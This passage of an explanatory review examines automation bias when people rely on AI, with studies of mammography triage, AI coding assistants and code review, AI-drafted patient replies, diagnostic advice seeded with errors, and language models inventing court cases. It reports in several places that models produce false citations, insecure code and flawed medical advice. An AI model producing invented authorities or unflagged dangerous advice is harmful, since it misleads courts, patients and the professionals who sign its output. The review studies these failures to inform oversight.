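Radiologists can reasonably give normal-tagged examinations less attention. They found one cancer per 160 women across the whole study, but only one per 4,300 among normal-tagged examinations in the control group. By the threshold formula from signal detection theory, a radiologist who trusts the tag should therefore require evidence about 27 times as strong before recalling a woman, and can miss some faint cancers while still using the tag well. The AI group had a shortfall of 16 cancers in 155,000 normal-tagged examinations, but overall its radiologists found about one more cancer per 1,000 women.

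### Omission by triage

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would happen if nobody read the examinations tagged as normal. The number of readings would fall by 56.7%, and the recall rate would be 15.0% lower than in the control group. The detection rate would be 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% higher when people read every examination, so on these numbers human reading of the normal-tagged examinations adds very little to detection.

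The calculation assumes that without human review, the programme would miss the 20 cancers found by radiologists who had mostly seen the tag. If the tag made them less attentive, the better estimate is the number radiologists find without it, about 36. That is still small next to the 1,679 cancers found in the AI group. But omission errors make human review appear less useful than it could be, and a programme that ends the review on that evidence also loses its means of discovering the mistake.

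A milder form of triage keeps one reader for low-risk examinations. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested it by randomly assigning 105,915 women to AI-supported screening (53,043 women) or standard double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the AI group, each examination went to one or two readers depending on the AI's risk score, and the AI also marked suspicious areas. About 90% of these examinations went to a single reader, according to Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

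A low score can then cause misses in two ways, by removing the second reader and by making the remaining one less careful. Let $C$ be the number of visible cancers among low-score examinations, $m$ the chance that a reader without the score misses one, and $r$ the chance that a second reader repeats the miss. If a single reader who knows the score misses with chance $m'$, triage adds

$$\text{extra misses} = C\,m' - C\,m\,r = C\,m\,(1-r) + C\,(m'-m)$$

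The first term counts the extra misses from removing the second reader, and the second counts the omission errors that the score induces. Suppose that a programme screens 100,000 women, and that $C$ is 45, $m$ is 0.4 and $m'$ is 0.6. Sossavi's second readers repeated 32 of 52 misses, so $r$ is 0.62. Double reading would miss about 11 of the 45 cancers, and triage would miss 27. Of the 16 extra misses, 7 come from removing the second reader and 9 from the influence of the score.

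The score's threshold also needs maintenance. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial installation of Google's system at 12 British sites, where the images differed enough from the earlier data that the team had to recalibrate the threshold. Under triage, an uncorrected difference like this could send more cancers to the low-risk group, and radiologists reading one examination at a time would be unlikely to notice.

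MASAI measured the misses by counting interval cancers, those found between screening rounds. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final comparison, and Sánchez summarises it together with the earlier results:

| Outcome | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
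| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI reduced the number of readings by 44%. The ratio of interval cancers in the AI group to those in the control group was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer at stage T2 or above (38 compared with 48).

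The higher sensitivity is weaker evidence than it looks, because of how the trial defines it:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\text{cancers found at screening}}{\text{cancers found at screening}+\text{interval cancers}}$$

Any extra cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, even one so slow-growing that it would never have caused symptoms. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, finding 6.4 cancers instead of 5.0 would still have raised sensitivity to 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from extra detection and the rest from fewer interval cancers. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

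The interval cancer results are more useful for judging omission errors. They make a large net harm from triage unlikely, because cancers missed by both the AI and a single reader would often appear later as interval cancers. A small harm is still possible. If the invented programme's 16 extra misses per 100,000 women all surfaced as interval cancers, they would add 9% to MASAI's control rate, an increase well within the confidence interval. The AI's marks may also have prevented enough misses elsewhere to hide such a loss, just as averages could hide losses with CAD.

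To separate the two, researchers would have to count interval cancers among low-score women only. They would compare women in the AI group with women in the standard group whose examinations the software had scored equally low without anyone seeing the score. PRAIM compared normal-tagged examinations in this way, but its radiologists chose whether to use the AI, and its interval cancer results were not yet available.

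## Accepting flawed code from AI assistants

An AI coding assistant produces the work itself, unlike breast-screening software, which comments on an existing image. The assistant proposes the next few lines, a whole function or a complete set of changes, and the programmer accepts, edits or rejects the proposal.

A programmer who accepts a faulty line from an AI assistant makes a commission error if the code itself, the documentation or a quick test would have revealed the fault. A programmer who overlooks the absence of a necessary line because the assistant neither wrote nor mentioned it makes an omission error. In Skitka's flight task, the two errors came from separate events, but a programmer can make both by accepting one proposal.

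The original definition of omission errors fits coding assistants less well. A cockpit monitor is meant to report faults, so the lack of an alert implies that there are none, but a coding assistant isn't meant to detect missing lines. Still, some programmers conclude that nothing is missing when a function runs and looks finished.

### One query with two flaws

Suppose that a programmer asks for a function that lets customers search their invoices, and the assistant proposes this:

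```python
@login_required
def search_invoices(text):
    return db.execute(
        "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE memo LIKE '%" + text + "%'")
```

The first line admits only logged-in customers. The function then pastes the customer's search text straight into a database command. In an attack called SQL injection, a customer can type database code instead of a search term to change the command, for instance to make it list other tables as well. Accepting the line that pastes the text is a commission error, because anyone who knows the rule against pasting can see the fault in it.

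The other flaw is a missing condition. Nothing limits the results to the customer's own account, so any customer can read everyone's invoices. A programmer who accepts the function without noticing this makes an omission error. A safe version repairs both flaws:

```python
    return db.execute(
        "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE memo LIKE ? AND account_id = ?",
        ["%" + text + "%", current_user.account_id])
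```

The question marks keep the search text separate from the command, and the second condition checks ownership, so fixing one flaw does not fix the other.

The example combines two flaws that Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) show in separate functions in *ABSENTIA*. They explain why the missing ownership check is harder to find than the injection flaw. The rule against injection is the same in every program, but a function without an ownership check would be correct in an application where all users share their invoices. The check could also be elsewhere in the program. To be sure it is missing, a reader has to know who should see what, and then look through code that isn't on the screen.

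Suppose an AI reviewer then reads the function, suggests a clearer name for it and reports no security problem, and a colleague approves the change. The colleague has made an omission error on both flaws, because the AI reviewer flagged neither. As a result, the injection flaw that the first programmer introduced through a commission error stays in the program.

Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, tested the tool on code samples with known vulnerabilities. Copilot often missed critical ones, including SQL injection, and commented mostly on style and typos. The tool may well have improved since.

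### Two early experiments

The first controlled studies of people writing code with an AI assistant, done in 2022 with early OpenAI models, reached opposite conclusions about security.

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 47 people, mostly students, had up to two hours to solve short security-related programming tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 33 of them to use an AI assistant and the other 14 to work without one. Both groups could search the internet. Two of the researchers graded the solutions to five of the tasks. The table leaves out solutions that were only partly secure or that they could not grade.

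| Task | Insecure, with assistant | Insecure, without | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 52% | 14% | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 0% | 0% | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from one folder (Python) | 73% | 50% | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 21% | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number as text (C) | 33% | 43% | 21% | 14% |

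Participants with the assistant did worse than those without it on every task except the one in C, yet on every task they rated their solutions as more secure, on average. Among those with the assistant, participants who wrote insecure solutions trusted it more than those who wrote secure ones.

The recordings include both kinds of error. One participant copied a database function that pasted the user's input into the command, as in the invoice example. Another asked for an encryption function, and the assistant's code did not return the authentication tag, a short value that reveals tampering. The participant therefore assumed the tag was unnecessary.

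The statistical evidence is weaker than the abstract's phrase "significantly less secure code" suggests. Across all five tasks, the effect of the assistant had a p-value of 0.056 after the researchers controlled for experience and security training. Among the individual tasks, only encryption came close to significance (p = 0.018), and it missed the stricter threshold they used because they were testing five tasks.

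Perry and colleagues also report the database task inconsistently. In their text, 7% of the participants without the assistant produced code open to injection, which gives p = 0.041. In their table, the figure is 21%, or 3 of 14 people. The table is probably right, because it accounts for all 14 participants and agrees with the other figures in the text. With 3 people instead of 1, the p-value rises to about 0.3.

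Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, gave 58 students two weeks to write eleven C functions for a shopping list. They randomly chose 29 students to receive suggestions from an AI assistant. Three of the researchers then read every submission without knowing which group it came from and counted the security bugs.

The students with the assistant had fewer severe bugs per line of code than the control group. A statistical test supported the claim that their rate was at most 10% higher than the control group's (p = 0.04), but the result fell just short of significance among functions that passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the security impact in this setting is small. They asked participants only for demographic information at the end, so they have no confidence ratings to compare with those in Perry's study.

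### Why the two studies disagree

The studies disagree much less on the tasks they have in common. On the C task, Perry's participants did no worse with the assistant, and none copied its output, partly because it kept producing code in other languages. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), an experiment on repairing vulnerable code, cites a third study, with 25 participants, in which GitHub's Copilot improved security on the harder of two memory-safety problems. The harm in Perry's study was in Python and JavaScript, where the assistant readily supplied working code that used an unsafe library or skipped a check.

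The unaided groups were also very different. Sandoval's unaided students wrote about two severe bugs in every function that compiled, so there was little room for an assistant to make things worse. In the assisted group, people wrote 60% of the code and 63% of the bugs, so the assistant's lines were about as buggy as theirs. The most common fault, with or without the assistant, was omitting a check for an empty pointer, a value that should give a location in memory but gives none.

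Sandoval's conclusion also depends on how one counts bugs. The assisted students had fewer severe bugs per line than the unassisted students, but slightly more per compiling function (2.21 compared with 2.09). They also completed more functions, so their compiling code contained 451 severe bugs in total, compared with 290. A company should use the per-line rate to judge whether each line is riskier, and the total to estimate how many vulnerabilities its product will have.

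Some bugs came from the assistant. Sandoval and colleagues traced one dangerous memory bug through the recordings of 24 students, and in 17 cases it first appeared in a suggestion. The students who accepted the most suggestions with this bug also had the most copies of it in their final code.

Neither study measured the excess error rate, because both compared everyone who had an assistant, including people who received good suggestions, with everyone who didn't. An experiment by Serafini and colleagues, which *Helpful or Harmful?* also summarises, came closer, using a version of ChatGPT rigged to recommend MD5, an outdated and insecure way to store passwords. Neither warnings nor changes to the assistant's instructions stopped the 76 participants from relying on it too much. Following its recommendation was a commission error, which participants could have caught by searching for MD5.

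### How often AI-written code is vulnerable now

Most later studies have tested the code itself, without human participants. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested seven models on 500 prompts each and checked the output with formal methods, which use mathematical proof to find inputs that make code misbehave. On average, 55.8% of the outputs were vulnerable, ranging from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. Stronger models have come out since, but *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study in which 45% of samples failed security tests and newer, larger models did no better.

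*Securing AI-Generated Code* also cites an analysis of 7,703 files in public GitHub repositories that developers had attributed to AI, only 12.1% of which had a detectable weakness. The laboratory studies may give higher figures because their prompts often ask for security-sensitive code. The GitHub files include ordinary code, and people may have corrected some of them.

These percentages measure how often the assistant fails, not how often people accept its flawed code. They also lack a comparison with code written by people. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) finds that people introduced more of the vulnerabilities in real projects than AI did, in every programming language studied. But people may also have written more of the code, so this doesn't show that AI's code is safer.

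The counts probably understate what the code leaves out. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) found flaws of content in generated programs, including 82 passwords and other credentials written directly into the code, and flaws of omission, including functions that accept uploaded files with incomplete checks or none. A scanner can search for a password-like string, but detecting a missing check requires information about which checks the program needs. Duarte and colleagues ran two widely used scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, on 30 real access-control flaws published since 2025, and neither detected any of them. A study that relies on such scanners would rate the invoice function as safe once someone had fixed the injection.

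Scanners also make mistakes in the other direction. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), only 65% of Semgrep's reports and 61% of CodeQL's matched the correct labels.

*VibeGuard* (2026) describes "vibe coding", in which a person states the goal in plain language, accepts the code without close inspection, and hands any error message back to the AI. By March 2026, a project at Georgia Tech had traced 74 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to AI coding tools. This is a minimum, because it includes only flaws that someone found and could attribute to a tool.

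### Reviewing code with planted faults

Most companies have a second person read new code before it is added to the product. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested whether an AI review helps that person. They planted 48 faults in small Java and Python programs, and 29 developers did 72 reviews. The developer worked alone in a third of the reviews, started from a GPT-4 review in another third, and started from a supposedly automatic review that pointed out every planted fault in the rest.

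Developers who started from the GPT-4 review kept 89% of its comments and looked mainly at the places it mentioned, while developers working alone commented on many different parts of the code. Those given the review reported more minor issues but no more serious ones, and they were no faster. Even the review that listed every fault saved no time, because the developers still had to check each comment.

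The narrowed attention could cause omission errors, but the study doesn't show that the developers made more of them. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) describes the AI review as counterproductive because it led people to overlook issues elsewhere. Tufano and colleagues report only that developers found no more serious issues with the AI review than without it. The developers may have found more issues in the places the AI mentioned and correspondingly fewer elsewhere, as could have happened with CAD. With 24 reviews in each condition and about 14 functional defects among the planted faults, the study was probably too small to detect a moderate drop in the number of issues found.

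Merely labelling code as AI-written seems to do less harm than a review. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they reviewed four Python files with planted faults. Some participants saw a comment saying that an AI tool had written certain passages, while others saw the same passages without the comment. Reviewers scrutinised the labelled code just as closely and spent more time on it. This is evidence against the idea that people relax simply because they know that code comes from an AI.

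The effort of making a correction probably matters more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Programmers constantly face a similar difference in effort. They can accept a function with one key, but correcting it may first take an hour of finding out what it should do, such as which customers should see which invoices.

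### A company that doubled its output

These experiments involved small programs and a few hours of work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review before they join the shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

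| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times the baseline, though He and colleagues attribute only part of this to AI, and their main estimate of its effect is 1.46 times. By the end, the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read.

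The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, faster than the percentage did, because the company was also producing more of them. For every 100 pull requests it produced at the start, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026 it produced 310 in the same length of time, and about 99 of those had none.

Among the rest, silent approvals became more common relative to comments. A silent approval may follow a careful reading that found no problems, but the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. One would expect this if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention and approved the pull requests they had no attention left for.

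Some evidence suggests that reviewers weren't careless with AI-written code. Pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than others of the same size by the same author in the same month, and reviewers took about 20% longer over them. They were also no less likely to get a human review. The strain fell on the whole review queue and doesn't seem to have come from special trust in AI-written code.

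### What flat revert rates can show

The company's quality measures changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged into the product fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change (reverts) also fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the one or two weeks after an AI-written change.

These figures are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If reviewers had let through many changes that crashed the product, the revert rate would have risen as developers undid them. He and colleagues draw this limited conclusion and say they cannot rule out costs to quality.

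A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a change and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. If $q$ is the share of merged changes with a serious fault, $d$ the chance that someone detects it in time, and $r$ the chance that they respond with a revert, then

$$\text{revert rate}=q\times d\times r$$

Suppose 10% of changes have a serious fault, developers detect 40% of these, and they revert half of those they detect. The revert rate is 2%, and 6 faults in every 100 changes go undetected. If the share of faulty changes rises to 16% and detection falls to 25%, the revert rate is still 2%, but 12 faults in every 100 changes go undetected. If there are also 3.1 times as many changes, the number of undetected faults rises about sixfold. These numbers are invented, but a company that replaces human reading with automatic approval could plausibly increase the share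 of faulty changes, $q$, and reduce the detection rate, $d$, together.

The measure works worst for omission errors. An injection flaw may be discovered by accident, since a customer who searches for "O'Brien" will cause an error. The missing ownership check causes no error, because honest customers still find the right invoices, along with a few extra ones. If the function fetches a single invoice by its number, as in Duarte's version, they see nothing wrong.

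A flaw of this type can stay unnoticed until someone exploits it. Duarte and colleagues describe one in OpenReview, a website that runs peer review for scientific conferences. In November 2025 the flaw exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions to one conference. Duarte and colleagues don't say that AI wrote the code, but a revert rate would not have revealed the flaw before the leak.

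Reverts also lag behind the changes they undo. When output is growing fast, the latest month's reverts come from an earlier, smaller set of changes, which lowers the revert rate. To find out how many faults review misses, a company could plant known faults in a small sample of changes before review, count how many pass, and then remove them.

### Whether tests and tools catch what readers miss

One counterargument is that people were never very good at finding faults by reading code. Software teams also have automatic tests, scanners and now AI reviewers, which don't get tired as the review queue grows. If these tools catch more faults than a hurried colleague would, the decline in human review may do little harm.

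The reply is strongest for faults in what the code contains. A scanner can trace a user's input from where it enters the program to the database command, and one set of rules works for every program in the same language. Running the scanner on every change would catch many injection flaws that reviewers approve.

Scanners alone do not help with missing checks; they found 0 out of 30. AI does better if someone organises its search. Duarte and colleagues had an AI agent look for the same flaws without guidance, and it found 3. Their system first lists every address at which the application accepts requests, then has the agent work out what rule the code should enforce at each one and try to construct a request that breaks it. With the same model, this system found 19 flaws, or 17 counting only those where it also reported no flaw in the corrected code.

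Developers who run the scanner would still have to judge its reports, since a second AI model confirmed only 51% of them. That many false reports could cause the "cry wolf" effect, and a clean report could lead developers to skip checking the code themselves. AI models can also rely too much on scanners, a problem that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) investigates.

Passing tests is weak evidence that code is secure. In Perry's study, one participant wrote tests for an insecure signing function and submitted the function when they passed. In Sandoval's study, the basic tests checked whether a shopping list worked, which had almost nothing to do with whether it was safe. Among the assisted students, functions that compiled averaged 2.21 severe bugs, and those that also passed the tests averaged 2.24. The control group's figures were 2.09 and 2.14.

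An AI reviewer may also overlook the same things as the AI that wrote the code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) raises this possibility but could not test it, because the data did not record which models were involved or what faults the code actually had. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), researchers planted one bug in each of several Python functions and asked Claude to review the code, which a model from the same family had written. Claude caught between 0% and 100% of the bugs, depending on how much a reader could tell from the code alone. On a function that calculated interest rates between known points, Claude questioned a harmless assumption about sorting and declared the wrong calculation correct in all five runs. Detection rates for models from other families also ranged from 0% to 100%, so using a different model does not reliably solve the problem.

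The same paper argues for specifications that a computer can run as tests. For the invoice function, one such test would log in as one customer, search for another customer's invoice and fail if it appears. It would catch the missing check no matter who wrote the function or how little of it the reviewer read. But someone has to think of the rule first, and if the assistant also drafts the specification, the programmer may accept one that omits the rule.

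## Accepting flawed AI-drafted text

A doctor or lawyer who signs text drafted by a language model can't test it by running it, as a programmer can with code, and has to check it against something else, such as the patient's message, the case file or a court's published opinion. As with generated code, the signer can accept wrong content (a commission error) or overlook missing content (an omission error).

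### Replies to patients

More than 100 American health systems use generative AI to help clinicians handle messages that patients send through online portals. A 2025 simulation in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* tested whether doctors catch mistakes in AI-drafted replies. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, the researchers asked 20 practising primary care physicians to review and edit 18 drafts, four of which contained a significant error.

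At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the flawed drafts unedited. Only one physician corrected all four errors.

Two of the drafts had wrong content: one misspelt a medication name and the other gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third gave no warning about urgent signs of a possible blood clot, so the physician had to notice that the warning was missing. The fourth answered a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, with general advice about stomach viruses. Sending that reply meant both accepting a wrong explanation and omitting the instruction to seek urgent care. Five of the 20 physicians caught the error.

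If at most seven physicians caught each of the other three errors, the group made at most 26 of a possible 80 corrections. One physician made four of them, so the other 19 averaged at most a little more than one each.

At least 13 physicians missed each error, but at most nine sent each flawed draft unedited, so at least four edited each draft and left the error in. They resemble the students in Manzey's experiment who opened every reading without taking in what it meant. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that researchers often measure how much clinicians change a draft. That measure can mislead when used to evaluate these tools, because a heavily edited reply can still contain the original error.

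All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so the simulation can't show how many more errors they made than they would have without AI. Doctors also misspell drug names and give outdated vaccine advice without AI, and some would miss a blood clot. The study could count how often physicians missed wrong content and missing content, but it had too few examples to show which is harder to catch. A difference in how often they missed the blood clot and the misspelling could come from the medical issues involved rather than from whether the content was missing or wrong.

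The rate of unedited replies is probably lower in clinics. The same scoping review found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of them before sending. In the simulation, physicians were asked to work from the drafts, whereas a clinician in practice can ignore a poor draft and write her own reply.

A draft can also omit something less dramatic than a blood clot warning, such as a question to the patient. A draft that doesn't ask when a swelling began can still read as a finished answer, and a physician who sends it may not learn a fact that would have changed the advice.

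### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

Unlike the patient-message study, in which every physician saw the same flawed drafts, a trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences randomly varied whether the AI advice was flawed. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports that 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with their usual sources, whenever they wished.

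The 22 physicians in the control group received the recommendations unchanged. For the other 22, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into three of the six. Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

| Measure | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
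| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the errors had no effect on those cases, the reasoning score on the three flawed cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, their score on the flawed cases fell by about 40 points. Both estimates are rough, because a physician who spotted one error may have distrusted correct advice on later cases.

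No group worked without AI, so the trial compares wrong advice with good advice. With $S$ as the average score under each condition, the measured gap has two parts:

$$S_{\text{good}}-S_{\text{wrong}}=(S_{\text{good}}-S_{\text{none}})+(S_{\text{none}}-S_{\text{wrong}})$$

The first part is help that the misled physicians didn't get. Only the second is harm compared with having no aid.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an American trial, compared physicians who had GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. Sánchez reports that the 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

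If good advice was worth 2 points in Qazi's trial, harm from flawed advice accounts for about 26 of the 28 points lost on the flawed cases. If the control group gained the full 16 points by copying ChatGPT's answers, harm still accounts for 12. The two trials used different doctors, cases and models, so these figures only suggest that the loss of good advice is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

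*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation in which wrong AI advice reduced the accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals significantly below their baseline. How much AI advice helps probably depends on experience. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased output greatly reduced these gains.

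The wrong advice in Qazi's trial led to commission errors. According to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, which reproduces the trial's registration, the researchers planned for the advice to contain subtle mistakes that trained doctors should still be able to identify.

Schwartz, Link and colleagues had predicted in *Black Box Warning* (2023) that language models would cause errors of both omission and commission in medicine. One of their examples of omission is advice that doesn't recommend removing a central venous catheter (a tube in a large vein) from a patient with a *Candida* yeast infection of the blood. The trial could hardly detect omission errors, because the scoring plan in its registration gave a physician 18 points for the most accurate diagnosis and at most 1 point for each of up to three next steps. A physician would therefore lose 1 point for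 leaving out a vital step, compared with up to 18 for accepting a wrong diagnosis.

The trial also can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped, as Sánchez points out, because every participant had received it.

In a successor trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. To test a remedy, the trial also showed half the physicians the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families.

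Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points per case, roughly half the loss estimated from the first trial. Both groups received flawed advice, so this trial doesn't measure the loss that advice causes.

The traffic light may have worked better than the "Verify" reminder in Skitka's study of student crews because it varied with the case, so a physician who sees a red light knows which advice to doubt. But the light is also an automated aid, and a green light on wrong advice could cause another commission error. In an example from Schwartz and colleagues, GPT-3.5 made two dangerous recommendations in a treatment plan for a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal brain infection. When they asked GPT-4 to assess the plan, it called the plan comprehensive.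 Both are older models from OpenAI, and raters from different model families may share fewer mistakes.

### Invented court cases

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, which language models sometimes invent. In 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such rulings, *AI Hallucination Cases*. Its entry for this ruling, *Mata v. Avianca*, lists ten fabricated cases. The lawyers could have found that any of the ten was fake by looking it up in a database of court opinions.

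Courts have since found the same failure many times, sometimes more than once by the same person. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports on a lawyer in a Massachusetts insurance dispute who relied on "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and holdings (a court's legal conclusions) in three filings.

Courts make the error too. The law firm Dechert's newsletter *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal court order that a law clerk had drafted with generative AI. The order cited an appeals decision that didn't exist, misidentified parties, invented passages of legislation and attributed declarations to fictitious people. Checking the draft against the case file would have revealed the wrong parties and the fictitious witnesses. The court said the draft should never have entered the record, so perhaps nobody had reviewed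 it.

The database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), up from about 712 in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks.

New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, a pace of about 200 for the whole quarter, though late additions may raise it. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. If he is right, the drafts contain fewer invented cases, and the decline is not evidence that people check the drafts more carefully.

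The database can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI. Charlotin states that it covers decisions in cases where AI produced invented content, a smaller set than all fake citations or all uses of AI in court. It also misses invented cases that no judge or opponent notices. For wholly invented cases, the rate without AI is probably close to zero, so nearly all of these errors are excess. For misdescribed cases, the rate without AI is unclear, since lawyers misread opinions long before they had language models.

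Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports LawDistrict's commercial analysis of 3,609 errors. The table combines its figures with the checks Hicks recommends, plus a text search for false quotations.

| Flaw in the draft | Error by the person who files it | What would reveal it | Share of the 3,609 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case that doesn't exist | Commission | Looking up the citation | 53% |
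| Real case, wrongly described | Commission | Reading the opinion | 26% |
| False quotation | Commission | Searching the opinion for the words | 20% |
| Real case that a court has since set aside | Commission | A citator, which tracks the later history of cases | No separate figure |
| Strong argument left out | Omission | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | No separate figure |

A simple lookup or text search would therefore have caught about 73% of the errors. The data include only errors that someone detected, so they probably overrepresent the easy ones and don't establish that most errors in AI-drafted filings are easy to find.

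It also misses omission errors almost entirely. Hicks describes a test by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from earlier filings or conceded points unnecessarily. Opposing lawyers gain by exposing an invented case, but they also gain by keeping quiet about an argument the other side forgot, so the judge may never learn of it.

Court rules focus on wrong content rather than omissions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a new state rule that requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer can comply with that rule and still file a brief that leaves out the best argument.

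### Fluent wording and the cost of checking

One explanation for these errors is that language models write fluently, and readers mistake fluency for accuracy. Another is that checking takes time and effort, so people skip it. A simple rule shows how the two could work together. A reader who weighs costs and benefits will check a statement if

$$\hat p\times L>c$$

where $\hat p$ is the reader's estimate of the chance that the statement is wrong, $L$ is the loss if a wrong statement goes out, and $c$ is the cost of the check. Fluent wording may lower $\hat p$. A difficult check has a high $c$.

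Schwartz and colleagues argue for the first explanation. They note that GPT-3.5 presented its dangerous meningitis advice in the same authoritative style as the correct parts of the plan, and warn that non-experts could easily overlook the errors. NEJM Clinician calls the danger a "fluency trap". But neither tested the effect of the wording itself. In Qazi's trial, both groups received advice written by ChatGPT, so its fluency can't explain the difference between the groups. Sánchez considers the effect of fluent language plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

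People also accept wrong advice even when it isn't written in fluent prose. Skitka's students followed terse cockpit messages, and Dratsch's radiologists followed suggestions that were just a category on a scale. In the patient-message study, at least 65% of physicians missed a misspelt drug name, which fluent wording should not disguise, although the fluent text around it may have encouraged them to skim.

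The evidence that effort matters is somewhat better. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. In the data-labelling experiment with 2,784 people, participants also made fewer corrections when correcting took extra work. Sánchez hypothesises that the effort of checking could explain why AI helps more with medical images than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can inspect a marked area quickly, while checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

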